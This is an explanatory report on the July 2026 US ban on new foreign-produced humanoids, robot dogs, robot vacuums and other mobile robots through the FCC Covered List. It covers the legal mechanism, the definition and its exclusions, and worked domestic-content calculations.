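# The US ban on new Chinese and other foreign-made humanoid robots and robot dogs

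## What the United States banned and how the ban works

In July 2026 the United States barred new models of foreign-made ground robots from its market. The ban covers humanoids (robots with a roughly human body plan), quadrupeds (four-legged robots, which most people call robot dogs) and simpler machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. On 27 July an interagency body convened by the White House sent a National Security Determination to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications and approves most electronic devices before anyone may import or sell them. On 28 July the FCC (2026) issued Public Notice DA 26-786, which added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. That list contains equipment and services that security authorities consider an unacceptable risk, and equipment on it cannot get a new FCC approval.

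The interagency body gave two reasons. It found that reliance on foreign-made robots is a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the American economy and national security. It also found that networked robots are a cybersecurity risk, because a hostile actor could use the data they collect to watch Americans or could take control of them remotely.

### How a security finding becomes an import ban

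The FCC, a communications regulator, can keep robots out of the country because almost every electronic product emits radio-frequency energy, either on purpose, as a Wi-Fi transmitter does, or by leaking it from its circuits. The FCC therefore requires most of these products to have an equipment authorization before anyone imports, markets or sells them. The authorization began as a check that a product's emissions stay within set limits. According to *Tip of the Spear*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), the requirement covers products with digital circuitry or power supplies as well as wireless devices. A robot that navigates with sensors and takes commands over a network has wireless parts, digital circuitry and a power supply. Each authorization covers a model, so a maker that holds one can ship any number of units of that model.

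Congress created the Covered List through the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*. According to its long title, the Act was meant to stop "certain Federal subsidies" from paying for risky communications equipment and to reimburse the cost of replacing it. Being on the list did not at first keep a manufacturer out of the wider market. That changed in November 2022, when the FCC released rules that ended new authorizations for telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The rules also restricted equipment from three other Chinese manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023). Since then, the 2019 Act has governed what goes on the list, and the FCC has used its own rules to deny authorization to the equipment on it. Presidents of both parties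 signed the laws behind this system. Donald Trump signed the 2019 Act, and Joe Biden signed the later Secure Equipment Act.

The process starts outside the FCC, when a qualifying national security body finds a risk. Little formal procedure governs how such a body reaches its finding. Goel and colleagues write that the National Security Council can convene a committee of officials from several agencies, then pass the question up to the agencies' deputy heads and then their heads, all on a short timetable. Few details about the membership of the body that judged the robots are public. Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls the body "unnamed".

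The FCC says that it must list equipment once it receives the finding. Section 2 of the Act provides that the Commission "shall place on the list" any equipment that meets its conditions, one of which is that the judgment of risk rest "exclusively" on determinations from the qualifying bodies. The FCC therefore may not add equipment because its own staff find it dangerous, or leave equipment off because they find it safe. The FCC's fact sheet (2026) on the robot listing states that "the Commission cannot update this list on its own". In the public notice, the FCC made one finding of its own, that the document it had received was a "specific determination" of the kind the Act describes, and concluded that the law required the listing.

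This account of the FCC's duty is mostly persuasive as a reading of the text, but the same provision refers to equipment "produced or provided by any entity", so it may not cover a whole category defined by where things are made. The account also makes the agency sound more passive than it was. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the determination and said the FCC was acting "in lock step" with the security agencies. The FCC also wrote the rules that give a listing its commercial effect, and it interprets them and decides when to waive them.

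Those rules apply when a manufacturer seeks approval for a product. Section 2.903(a) forbids the authorization of covered equipment, and Section 2.911 requires every applicant to certify that its product is not covered. Since 28 July, a company seeking approval for a new mobile robot has therefore had to certify that the robot falls outside the entry. A false certification is risky because, as Goel and colleagues report, the FCC has investigated misrepresentation in authorization applications. A company that cannot truthfully certify gets no authorization, and without one it cannot import, market or sell the model, apart from limited exceptions for uses such as research and development. The only other route is a Conditional Approval, an exemption that only the Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) can grant for robots.

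The government could have acted through the Commerce Department, which already restricts foreign technology in connected vehicles. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) treats the vehicle rule as the closest existing parallel to the robot ban, which borrows from it in defining a covered robot. The Commerce rule targets products with a link to China or Russia, and its prohibitions phase in by model year, beginning with 2027 for software and 2030 for connectivity hardware. The robot ban applies to every foreign country and took effect on the day of the notice. Goel and colleagues think that this speed and the number of products that need FCC approval are among the main reasons the administration has come to prefer the FCC for this kind of work.

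### What the ban covers and what it leaves alone

The ban dates from 28 July. In the same notice, the FCC also listed foreign-produced power inverters, which convert electricity between direct and alternating current, for instance to connect solar panels to the grid. On 20 August, after a second determination from the Department of War, the FCC (2026) narrowed the inverter entry to connected inverters designed to run in parallel with the utility grid and exempted those eligible for a federal manufacturing tax credit. The FCC also issued further guidance on robots in August, but it did not change the definition of a covered robot.

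The entry names no country, and the fact sheet describes the listed products as foreign-made "regardless of the nationality of origin", so a humanoid from Germany or South Korea needs an exemption just as a Chinese one does. Even an American company's robot can count as foreign, because the test is whether it qualifies as a "domestic end product". This term from procurement law depends on where the maker builds the robot and how much of its component cost is domestic. Some early coverage nevertheless presented the measure as a ban on Chinese robots, including the headline of Sweezy (2026), *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats*.

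The ban applies to all foreign countries, but news coverage that presented it as a move against China was largely right about its purpose. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) calls the prohibition "country-agnostic on its face but widely understood to target technology produced in China". Quartz's *FCC bans foreign humanoid robot imports* (2026) also describes it as aimed at China, which dominates the world market for these machines. The prohibition is no lighter for US allies, so German and Korean manufacturers face the same restrictions as Chinese ones.

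The ban applies only to new models. Anyone who owns a foreign-made robot may keep using it, and retailers may keep importing and selling any model the FCC had already authorized, including units not yet built. Sidley warns that a robot already developed, or even sitting in a warehouse, on 28 July is not exempt if the FCC had not authorized it by then. Morrison Foerster notes that a new variant of an approved model also needs its own authorization. A foreign maker can therefore keep selling its mid-2026 models in the United States while releasing their successors elsewhere. However, the FCC restricts changes to approved models and could later act against the old approvals.

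According to the fact sheet, the listing also does not affect sales to the federal government or use by its agencies. This exception does not cover state or city police forces, public universities or private contractors buying for themselves, so they have to choose among models that are domestic, exempt or already approved.

The FCC's listing covers more than humanoids and robot dogs. The fact sheet gives the two as examples of mobile robots, but news reports treated them as the whole category. An "advanced robotic device" is, in brief, a connected, sensor-equipped machine that weighs more than 4.4 pounds and moves over the ground, with or without legs, at a distance from its operator. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that robot vacuums and lawn mowers are included, which the FCC confirmed only in supplementary guidance. Sidley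 adds warehouse robots, sidewalk delivery robots and the four-legged machines that inspect industrial sites. In August the FCC also advised that automated guided vehicles, the carts that carry goods around warehouses, may be covered even when they only follow fixed paths, as Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports. The exclusions include drones, cars, medical devices and robot arms bolted to a factory floor.

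The category deliberately includes household robots. According to Sidley, the evidence for the determination includes a security flaw found in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of home robots. Buyers who have never considered owning a humanoid may well first encounter the ban when shopping for a robot vacuum.

### From named companies to whole categories

The robot entry belongs to a new type of listing that was only seven months old when the FCC adopted it. The Covered List attached to the July notice gives the sequence:

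| Date of listing | What the FCC added | How the entry identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | By company |
| March and September 2022 | Kaspersky security products; services from China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Pacific Networks and ComNet | By company |
| July 2024 | Kaspersky antivirus software | By company |
| 22 December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | By place of production |
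| 23 March 2026 | Consumer routers | By place of production |
| 7 July 2026 | Telephone and data services from Digitalsystem Technology | By company |
| 28 July 2026 | Power inverters and advanced robotic devices | By place of production |

For more than four years, each addition to the list named a company, so a buyer could check a supplier against it. The first exception was the December 2025 drone entry, which covered foreign-produced drones in general, whoever made them, and their critical components. Congress had ordered the security agencies to decide only on certain drones by a deadline, with the FCC to act on the result. The router listing in March 2026 was also defined by place of production, but it covered only consumer-grade devices for the home. Soon afterwards, Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026)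 noted that an entry defined this way had implications beyond any one company and might signal broader action. The inverter and robot listings followed within four months.

Each time, the FCC acted by the next business day. The drone determination is dated Sunday 21 December, and the listing followed on Monday. The router determination is dated Friday 20 March, and the FCC acted the following Monday. The robot listing came one day after the determination. A manufacturer that learned of the determination from the FCC's announcement had no time to finish a pending application.

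Because the new entries list robots by place of production, their makers avoid some of the burdens placed on companies that the Covered List names, such as Huawei. Named companies face further restrictions, including extra filing requirements and limits on doing business with certain FCC-regulated companies, such as submarine cable operators. The FCC stated in the July notice that these do not apply to the new entries. A foreign robot maker can still seek approval for products in categories that are not on the list, unless another restriction applies.

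The FCC also keeps changing entries of this type after it first publishes them. It updated the drone entry four times between January and July 2026. In January, for example, it exempted models on a Pentagon list of cleared drones, and in June it allowed toy drones again. The January exemption now runs until the start of 2028. Goel and colleagues see a pattern in which the FCC first issues a sweeping listing, then adds clarifications and exemptions over the next weeks and months, and for some products eventually moves to restrict the models it had left on sale. It did so for drones on 17 July 2026, eleven days before the robot ban, by proposing to stop imports of certain models it had already approved.

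## Checking whether a robot is covered

Before making the certification that the FCC requires, a robot maker has to check its robot against the definition of an "advanced robotic device". The definition comes from the interagency body's National Security Determination, and the FCC adopted it without changes. Kerai (2026), in *FCC Covered List Expands to include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, divides the check into two steps. The maker first checks whether the robot meets every condition in the definition, then whether an exclusion applies. Kerai manages certification programs at Nemko, a testing company that reviews authorization applications. The check matters only for robots that count as foreign-produced and whose models had no FCC authorization before 28 July.

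### The four conditions

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, an alert from another law firm, gives the definition almost in full. It covers a "mechanical mobile device", including autonomous mobile robots, humanoids and quadrupeds, that meets all of these conditions:

1. It is capable of locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation or movement on the ground.
2. It works at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, acting on commands, on sensor data or on both.
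3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kilograms), counting any ground station or docking station.
4. It contains a sensor that can perceive its environment, a component that can provide a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that handles autonomous navigation or movement perception, data collection, or remote command and control.

A robot must meet all of these conditions to be covered, but several of them contain alternatives, and meeting one alternative is enough. A robot therefore does not have to be autonomous. For example, a humanoid that a person steers from another room is covered because it acts on commands sent from a distance and its software handles remote control.

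Some published summaries get the definition wrong. Tennant's *FCC Robotics FAQ Resource Center*, a customer guide from an American maker of floor-cleaning machines, lists both autonomous navigation and remote operation as features of a covered robot, although the definition requires only one of them. Tom's Guide's *The US government just banned almost all robot vacuums* joins the sensor and the network connection with "or", although a robot must have both to be covered.

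The connection requirement is easy to meet. Wired and wireless links both count, and Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Bluetooth is enough. The phrase "in either direction" most naturally means that only one direction has to be fast, so a robot that uploads video quickly but receives commands over a slow link would still qualify. The requirement also depends on what the component can do rather than how the owner uses it, so a maker could not avoid the ban by shipping a robot with its Wi-Fi switched off. A robot whose only connection is a simple infrared remote control would not meet the requirement.

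Software counts whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, so moving the controls to the cloud does not exempt a robot. The definition also includes firmware and AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Robots without AI can also be covered, because conventional control software meets the condition.

The 4.4-pound weight limit includes the dock, so a 3-pound robot with a 2-pound charging station exceeds it. The definition has no rule for docks sold separately. A company that made the dock optional to stay under the limit would be relying on an untested interpretation, which it would have to certify to the FCC.

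The definition applies to whole machines. The December drone entry also covers critical components, but Sidley explains that the robot entry has no such list, so a motor or battery sold on its own is not covered. Foreign parts still matter in the separate calculation of whether a finished robot is foreign-produced.

A maker is unlikely to succeed in arguing that a footnote to the Covered List exempts its robot. The footnote limits categories on the list to equipment capable of certain functions that the 2019 Act describes, such as giving visibility into the user data it handles. But the last function in the Act is a catch-all for equipment "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk" to national security or to Americans' safety, and the interagency body has already found that foreign-produced robots as a class pose such a risk.

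### The six exclusions

A machine can meet all four conditions and still escape the entry if it belongs to one of six excluded groups.

The exclusion for road vehicles uses the Commerce Department's definition of a "connected vehicle". Kerai summarizes this as a mechanically powered vehicle, made primarily for public streets, roads and highways, whose onboard systems communicate wirelessly with other networks or devices. The robot ban therefore doesn't cover self-driving taxis. It doesn't cover self-driving heavy trucks either, because the exclusion applies to connected vehicles "of any gross weight". Commerce's own rule doesn't apply above 10,000 pounds, so neither measure covers heavier trucks for now. According to Sidley, Commerce has said it intends to deal with commercial vehicles separately.

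This exclusion does not cover delivery robots built mainly for sidewalks, and the law firm Cooley (2026) says the definition appears to include delivery robots that travel over land. A larger delivery vehicle that drives in traffic with no one aboard is much more likely to count as a connected vehicle.

The robot definition excludes vehicles that operate only on a rail line, drones, and underwater vehicles that can operate without a human occupant. Drones are still restricted because they have their own entry on the Covered List. The law firm Pillsbury warns that a product outside the robot definition may still be subject to other restrictions on the list.

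The medical exclusion applies to any product classified as a device under section 513 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, including surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs, whichever route the product took through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Being used in a hospital does not qualify a robot for the exclusion, so a cart that carries linen between wards would be covered by the ban like any other mobile robot unless it had such a classification.

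The last exclusion covers a "fixed, stationary, non-mobile robot" and lists the common kinds of factory arm. The list ends with the words "intended for industrial or medical use", so it is unclear whether a fixed robot in a restaurant kitchen qualifies. This makes little practical difference, because a robot that cannot move around is not a "mobile device" and so doesn't meet the definition even without the exclusion.

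### Seven machines checked against the definition

The table applies both steps to seven machines, two of them from the Chinese company Unitree. "Covered" means a new foreign-produced model of this kind could not get FCC authorization without an exemption.

| Machine | Weight and connection | Result | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | About 77 pounds; Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Covered | Meets all four conditions; no exclusion applies |
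| Unitree Go2 robot dog | About 33 pounds; Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Covered | Meets all four conditions; no exclusion applies |
| Robot vacuum with a dock | Usually over 4.4 pounds with the dock; Wi-Fi | Covered | The dock counts toward the weight |
| Mobile warehouse robot | Far over the limit; usually on the warehouse network | Covered | Moves on the ground but is not made for public roads |
| Factory arm bolted to the floor | Far over the limit; often wired to a network | Not covered | Cannot move around; also excluded as a fixed robot |
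| Surgical robot | Far over the limit; often networked | Not covered | Excluded as a medical device |
| Toy robot weighing 2 pounds, with no dock | Under the limit; Bluetooth | Not covered | Too light |

The two Unitree machines are the easiest cases because they weigh many times the limit, carry sensors to perceive their surroundings, and belong to types that the definition names. The surgical robot shows why the second step is necessary. Some surgical systems sit on wheeled bases and connect to hospital networks, so a maker might have trouble showing that they don't meet the four conditions, but the medical exclusion exempts them anyway.

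The toy isn't covered, but only because of its weight, since the robot entry, unlike the drone entry, has no exemption for toys. A heavier toy that moves around, senses its surroundings and connects to a phone could be covered. Stacey Higginbotham, a policy fellow at Consumer Reports, includes such toys among the affected products in *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*.

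### How robot vacuums and lawn mowers came to be included

The definition doesn't name vacuums or mowers, and its conditions appeared only in an appendix to the public notice. The FCC fact sheet gave only humanoids and quadrupeds as examples, so early news reports described a ban on Chinese humanoids, according to Techlicious' *The US Just Banned Your Next Robot Vacuum and Lawn Mower*.

The correction came a day later, when Katie Gorscak, the FCC's media relations director, told The Verge that robot vacuums were included, according to 9to5Mac's *Almost all future robot vacuums were just banned by the US government*. PCMag then reported that the FCC had confirmed the same for robot lawn mowers, according to The Gadgeteer's *Why the FCC Could Make Your Next Robot Vacuum Harder to Buy* (2026). K&L Gates writes that the FCC's FAQ includes both products "if they meet the definition".

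This guidance did not extend the ban, because a typical robot vacuum already met the conditions on 28 July. *FCC Restricts Future Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums*, from the review site Vacuum Wars, concludes that most modern models meet all the conditions, usually passing the weight limit once the dock is counted. Chu's (2026) *Robotic vacuums swept up in new US crackdown over national security risks*, published by Fox Business, also correctly reports that only "certain" foreign-made vacuums were affected. A basic vacuum with no network connection would fall outside the definition, as would a mower that follows a buried boundary wire and has no data link.

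The government probably included vacuums deliberately, since the determination cites hacked household robots as part of its evidence, although Tom's Hardware suggested that the inclusion might have been inadvertent. Manufacturers might still not have expected the measure to cover vacuums, since neither of the FCC's two examples resembles one.

The manufacturers' statements suggest that they were still working out the consequences, though none disputed that vacuums were covered. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, told Tom's Guide that it was working with the FCC "to better understand its implementation and potential impact". Anker, the company behind the Eufy brand, said it was seeking clarity on future products, and the Chinese maker Dreame was reviewing the details. Segway Navimow, which makes robot mowers, was already considering applying for Conditional Approval. A week after the announcement,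 an industry insider in China still said only that leading vacuums and mowers "will likely be included", Yicai (2026) reported.

### Automated guided vehicles and other hard cases

Law firms have given different advice about automated guided vehicles. These carts follow a set route, such as one marked by magnetic tape or a buried wire, while autonomous mobile robots can plan their own routes. K&L Gates wrote on 3 August that an automated guided vehicle in a warehouse "may sit entirely outside the listing", depending on its features. Morrison Foerster lists automated guided vehicles among the machines that the definition covers.

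The text supports Morrison Foerster's reading. It gives autonomous mobile robots as an example, but none of its conditions requires a robot to choose its own path. A guided cart moves on the ground and works away from its supervisor, on commands or sensor data. If it also has an obstacle sensor, a network connection and control software, it meets the definition. None of the exclusions applies, because the cart is not made for public roads and the tape it follows is not a rail line. The FCC used similar reasoning in its August guidance that these vehicles may be covered. According to Crowell & Moring, it pointed out that they operate at a distance from a human.

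The word "may" allows for exceptions. An older cart that follows a wire and has no network connection would not be covered, so K&L Gates' advice to check each product line is still sound. It is less clear whether shuttles that run only on rails inside warehouse shelving are covered, because the definition excludes vehicles that operate only on a "rail line" without specifying whether that means a railway or any fixed rail.

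A factory arm fixed in place is excluded, but mounting it on a base that drives itself makes it part of a mobile machine. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group that supports the measure, counts "articulated arms with mobile bases" as covered. This is the better reading, because the exclusion requires the robot to be fixed, stationary and non-mobile, and the combined machine is none of these. A factory that buys the arm and the base separately should therefore check whether the base is itself a covered robot.

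It is less clear whether the ban covers arms with more limited movement. An arm that slides along a track bolted to the floor is probably outside the ban because it resembles a gantry robot, which travels along fixed beams and is named in the exclusion. An arm on a cart that workers push between stations cannot travel by itself, which is a good reason to think it does not meet the movement condition. But it is not exactly "fixed" either, and Morrison Foerster warns companies to be careful with nominally fixed machines that someone can reposition.

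The text and the reported guidance conflict most sharply over pool-cleaning robots. *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned* (2026), a news article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the FCC confirmed household pool-cleaning robots are covered. Many of these machines crawl along the bottom of a pool, which arguably counts as movement on the ground. But they are also uncrewed underwater vehicles, which the definition excludes. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the exclusion should apply, because it covers even machines that meet every condition. A manufacturer that certified a pool robot on that basis would still be taking a risk, because the FCC reportedly disagrees. Asking FCC staff would be safer, since under the July notice they will give guidance to applicants, test laboratories and certification bodies on how the new entries apply.

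## Calculating whether a robot counts as foreign-made

A robot that meets the definition falls under the ban only if it also fails the "domestic end product" test. The interagency body took that test from section 25.101(a) of the federal procurement rules, which implements the Buy American law favoring American goods in federal purchasing. Sidley writes that no earlier Covered List entry used a trade-law standard as its definition.

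The test in the Code of Federal Regulations, *48 CFR 25.101* (2026), has two requirements. The maker must manufacture the robot in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65% of the robot's total component cost if it is delivered from 2024 through 2028, or more than 75% if it is delivered from 2029. A humanoid built in Mexico fails even if all its parts are American, and one built in Texas fails if Chinese parts make up most of its component cost.

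A robot that meets both requirements is outside the ban, although it still needs an ordinary FCC authorization. This status has no expiry date, whereas drones that pass the same test get only a temporary exception. The FCC could still refuse to authorize a robot for other reasons. According to K&L Gates, the FCC adopted a rule on 22 July against authorizing devices that contain a "logic-bearing" hardware component from a company named on the Covered List, such as Huawei. Once that rule takes effect, the FCC could refuse a mostly American robot because it contains a single Huawei chip.

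### What counts as a component and how to price it

The Code of Federal Regulations' *48 CFR 25.003* (2022) defines a component as an article, material or supply that goes directly into the end product. In a humanoid, the components would usually include the actuators (the motorized units that move the joints), the battery pack, the cameras, the onboard computer and the frame. The whole cost of a component counts as domestic or foreign depending on where the component is manufactured, regardless of where its parts come from. For example, the whole cost of an actuator manufactured in Michigan with Chinese magnets is domestic.

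A robot maker can therefore raise its domestic share by manufacturing large subassemblies in the United States, even from imported parts. The limits of this approach are uncertain because the procurement rules do not define "manufactured". A company that only bolts together an imported actuator kit might struggle to justify counting the actuator as American. If it assembled the actuator on the same line as the robot, the FCC might also treat each imported piece as a component of the robot.

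The cost of a component that the robot maker buys is the purchase price plus transport to the factory and any import duty. The cost of a component that it makes itself includes manufacturing expenses and a share of overhead, but no profit. The calculation excludes the cost of assembling the finished robot, so American wages for final assembly do not raise the domestic share.

Two of the law firms describe the calculation inaccurately. Morrison Foerster compares the cost of domestic components with the cost of the finished product, and K&L Gates compares it with the device's "total value". Either method would make the test harder to pass, because a finished robot costs more than its components.

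Makers also need to know where their parts come from, because components of unknown origin generally count as foreign, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). It also warns companies not to rely only on customs origin or a country-of-assembly label, since those follow different rules. A buyer therefore can't tell from a label whether a robot counts as foreign-made under the ban.

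The procurement definition treats a foreign component as domestic if the purchasing agency has determined that American producers cannot supply enough components of that kind at satisfactory quality. However, no agency is purchasing anything when a company applies to the FCC, so it is unclear who could make that determination for a robot. A separate, stricter rule covers products made mainly of iron or steel, but most of a robot's component cost is normally in its motors, electronics and battery.

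### Why design and software do not decide the result

Neither requirement concerns where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* notes that a product designed by a non-US company may escape the ban if the company produces it in the United States. Morrison Foerster writes that American research and intellectual property will not by themselves exempt a robot manufactured abroad. The router listing is stricter because it counts design and development as stages of production.

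It is less clear whether a separately purchased software license could count as a component. The definition covers articles, materials and supplies, which suggests it is limited to physical goods. A company just short of 65% would take a risk by adding the price of American software to its domestic total.

This approach fits the government's supply-chain concern better than its cybersecurity concern. A robot with American hardware could pass while running software written in China, even though the interagency body warned that hostile actors might take control of robots remotely. A robot with mostly Chinese motors would fail even if its software were American. The Department of War considers where a robot's design and software come from only when a company seeks an exemption.

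### A worked example

Suppose a company assembles a humanoid in Ohio from components costing $20,000. The table uses invented prices to show how the result changes with the origin and cost of the parts.

| American components | Foreign components | Domestic share | Delivered through 2028 | Delivered from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13,500 | $6,500, from China | 67.5% | Passes | Fails |
| $13,000 | $7,000, from China | Exactly 65% | Fails | Fails |
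| $13,000 | $7,000, with Korean actuators replacing Chinese ones | Exactly 65% | Fails | Fails |
| $15,000 | $5,000, from China | Exactly 75% | Passes | Fails |
| $13,500 | $6,500, from China, plus $1,625 in new import duty | 62.4% | Fails | Fails |

With $13,500 of American components out of a $20,000 total, the robot passes because its domestic share is 67.5%. With exactly $13,000 it fails, because the share must exceed 65%. From 2029, the company would need more than $15,000 of American components if the total stayed the same.

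Suppose assembly adds $5,000 to the cost of the robot with $13,500 of American parts, bringing the total to $25,000. The regulation leaves out the assembly cost, so the domestic share is still 67.5%. Morrison Foerster describes the test as using the finished robot's cost, which would incorrectly give 54%.

Replacing Chinese actuators with Korean ones at the same price does not help a robot pass the test, because both count as foreign, even though the switch might reduce dependence on China. Sidley contrasts this test with the Pentagon's purchasing rules, which give credit for components from "qualifying" partner countries. A Japanese gearbox could therefore help a robot qualify as domestic in a Pentagon purchase but not under the FCC listing.

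Import duties can change the result even if the robot stays the same. A new 25% duty on the $6,500 of Chinese parts would add $1,625, bringing the total component cost to $21,625. The domestic share would drop from 67.5% to 62.4%, too low for the robot to pass. A tariff meant to encourage American manufacturing could therefore subject an American-assembled robot to the ban.

Paying more for American parts raises the domestic share. If the company replaced $1,500 of Chinese parts with American parts at the same price, the robot's domestic share would be exactly 75%, and it would still fail in 2029. If the American parts cost $3,000 instead, the share would be $16,500 out of $21,500, or 76.7%, and the robot would pass. A company close to the limit therefore has to repeat the calculation when prices, duties or suppliers change.

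The procurement rule sets the percentage by year of delivery, but the FCC authorizes each model only once. If the company obtained authorization for the 67.5% robot in 2028, units delivered in 2029 would no longer meet the test. The FCC's notices do not cover this case. Its practice of leaving existing authorizations in place suggests that sales could continue, but a maker planning a long production run would be safer designing for 75% from the start.

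### The threshold for 2029

Law firms disagree on the threshold for later years. Sidley, Morrison Foerster and Fenwick put it at 75% from 2029. K&L Gates puts it at 70%, citing the FCC's FAQ. DLA Piper (2026) puts it at 75% for 2029 and 60% from 2030.

The correct figure is 75% for items delivered "starting in calendar year 2029", and the regulation does not reduce it later. The FCC used the same figure in its August notice on power inverters, which relies on the same section of the procurement rules. Even if the FAQ gave 70% for robots, an informal answer could not change the threshold in a regulation that the determination had adopted. DLA Piper's 60% probably comes from the regulation's awkward sentence structure, which gives a general figure of 60% and then replaces it with 65% for 2024 through 2028 and 75% from 2029.

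The government could still change the regulation before 2029. Washington Technology's *FAR Overhaul final rules stall as OMB weighs changes* (2026) reported in April that a rewrite of the procurement rules had stalled at the White House budget office. The draft kept the 65% and 75% thresholds, but the office may want to revise them to match a March executive order. Such a change might affect robots and inverters differently, because in August the FCC wrote the percentages into its definition of a foreign-produced inverter, while the robot definition only refers to the procurement rule. If the rule changed, companies could dispute whether the robot test had changed with it.

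### Whether off-the-shelf robots escape the component test

Morrison Foerster writes that the component-cost requirement does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf goods, roughly those already sold in quantity on the open market. Morgan Lewis also says the requirement is generally waived for such goods, although the maker must still manufacture them in the United States. If the waiver applies to the robot ban, a company could assemble a robot in the United States entirely from Chinese parts and sell it without an exemption. Whether it applies matters to businesses planning American assembly, such as the robot distributor RoboStore, which intends to build in New York.

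The waiver is in section 25.101(a), the provision that the determination cites, and it applies to "acquisitions" of off-the-shelf items. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the waiver is irrelevant here because the Covered List governs sale, marketing and importation rather than acquisitions. *25.100 Scope of subpart* (2026) gives this argument some support, because it limits this part of the procurement rules to supplies acquired for use in the United States.

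However, regulators wrote the whole test for government purchasing, which weakens the argument. Section 25.101(a) begins by restricting the purchase of supplies, and its percentages depend on when a supplier delivers them. If the FCC can apply those provisions to a company that sells nothing to the government, the word "acquisitions" alone is not a reason for it to ignore the waiver. The definition of a domestic end product in section 25.003 also includes off-the-shelf items manufactured in the United States, without mentioning an acquisition.

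The FCC's wording is better evidence against the waiver. In its August notice, the FCC described a domestic inverter as one manufactured in the United States with domestic components above the threshold, and it made no exception for off-the-shelf goods. In its account of the FAQ, K&L Gates also treats the 65% threshold as a condition every robot must meet. Applying the waiver would also undermine the ban's supply-chain purpose, since an American assembly plant could still depend entirely on foreign parts.

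Even if the waiver applied, a new robot might not qualify. The procurement rules define an off-the-shelf item as a commercial product that companies sell in substantial quantities and offer to the government without modification. A maker cannot sell a new model in the United States until the FCC authorizes it, so it would probably have to rely on sales abroad to meet the quantity requirement. The foundation wants the FCC to reject the waiver so that startups face the same sourcing standard as companies with robots already on the market.

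The FCC did not settle the question for robots in its July or August notice. Crowell & Moring reports no ruling on it in the August FAQ update, and Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots* found nothing about imported parts in the FCC's guidance. The waiver probably does not apply, given how the FCC described the same test for inverters. A company that wants to rely on the waiver should ask FCC staff for written guidance before certifying that its robot is not covered.

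### Where the parts of American humanoids come from

Whether an American-assembled humanoid passes is likely to depend on where its actuators are made. A humanoid needs dozens of them, and analysts often put them at around half of its component cost. A robot with imported actuators could therefore not exceed about 50% domestic content, even if every other part were American. With American-made actuators, it would need a little over 15 percentage points more from other domestic parts to pass before 2029.

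Many of the parts inside an actuator come from Asia. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which electric motors use, and Japanese and Chinese companies are major suppliers of precision gears. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Robbins (2026), testifying on behalf of AUVSI, a trade group for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told a House subcommittee that the United States needs secure supply chains for critical inputs, including rare-earth magnets.

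The domestic-content test does little to reduce this dependence on foreign magnets, because a magnet inside an American-made actuator does not count separately. Likewise, a battery pack made in the United States can count as domestic even if its cells come from China. A computer module from an American company such as Nvidia counts as foreign if it is made in Asia. Cameras and other sensors also count as domestic or foreign based on where they are made.

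In the best-known cost estimate, Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the second-generation Optimus would cost about $46,000 to build with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. The gap suggests that the cheaper version relies heavily on Chinese parts. The more expensive version could still count as foreign-made, because its parts could come from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, and parts from all of those places count as foreign.

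A company's nationality is a poor guide to whether its robots count as foreign-made. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Atlas humanoid, is owned by the South Korean group Hyundai, which announced in January 2026 that its parts company, Hyundai Mobis, would supply actuators for Atlas. The actuators count as domestic if Mobis makes them in the United States, even though it is a Korean company. If it makes them in South Korea, they count as foreign, and Atlas probably would too.

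Public information does not establish whether Atlas, Optimus or any other leading American humanoid would pass. Finding out would require a list of each robot's components with their prices and places of manufacture, which companies usually keep confidential. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the ban but accepts that American makers may find the 65% threshold "very difficult" to meet in the short run. It wants the Department of War to exempt companies that assemble robots in the United States with parts from secure allied suppliers and have a credible plan to switch to domestic suppliers.

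## Selling and updating models approved before the ban

Dealers may keep importing and selling foreign-made robots that the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026, and owners in the United States may keep using them. Makers may patch the software until at least 2029, but the hardware must stay largely unchanged. Authorizations don't expire, so a model can remain on sale for years unless the FCC acts against it.

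### Checking a model's authorization

A seller first needs to know which of two FCC authorization routes the maker used. Under certification, an FCC-recognized body reviews the maker's test data, and the product gets an FCC ID that anyone can look up in the FCC's public database. Under a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the supplier has the product tested and declares that it complies. The FCC keeps no register of these declarations.

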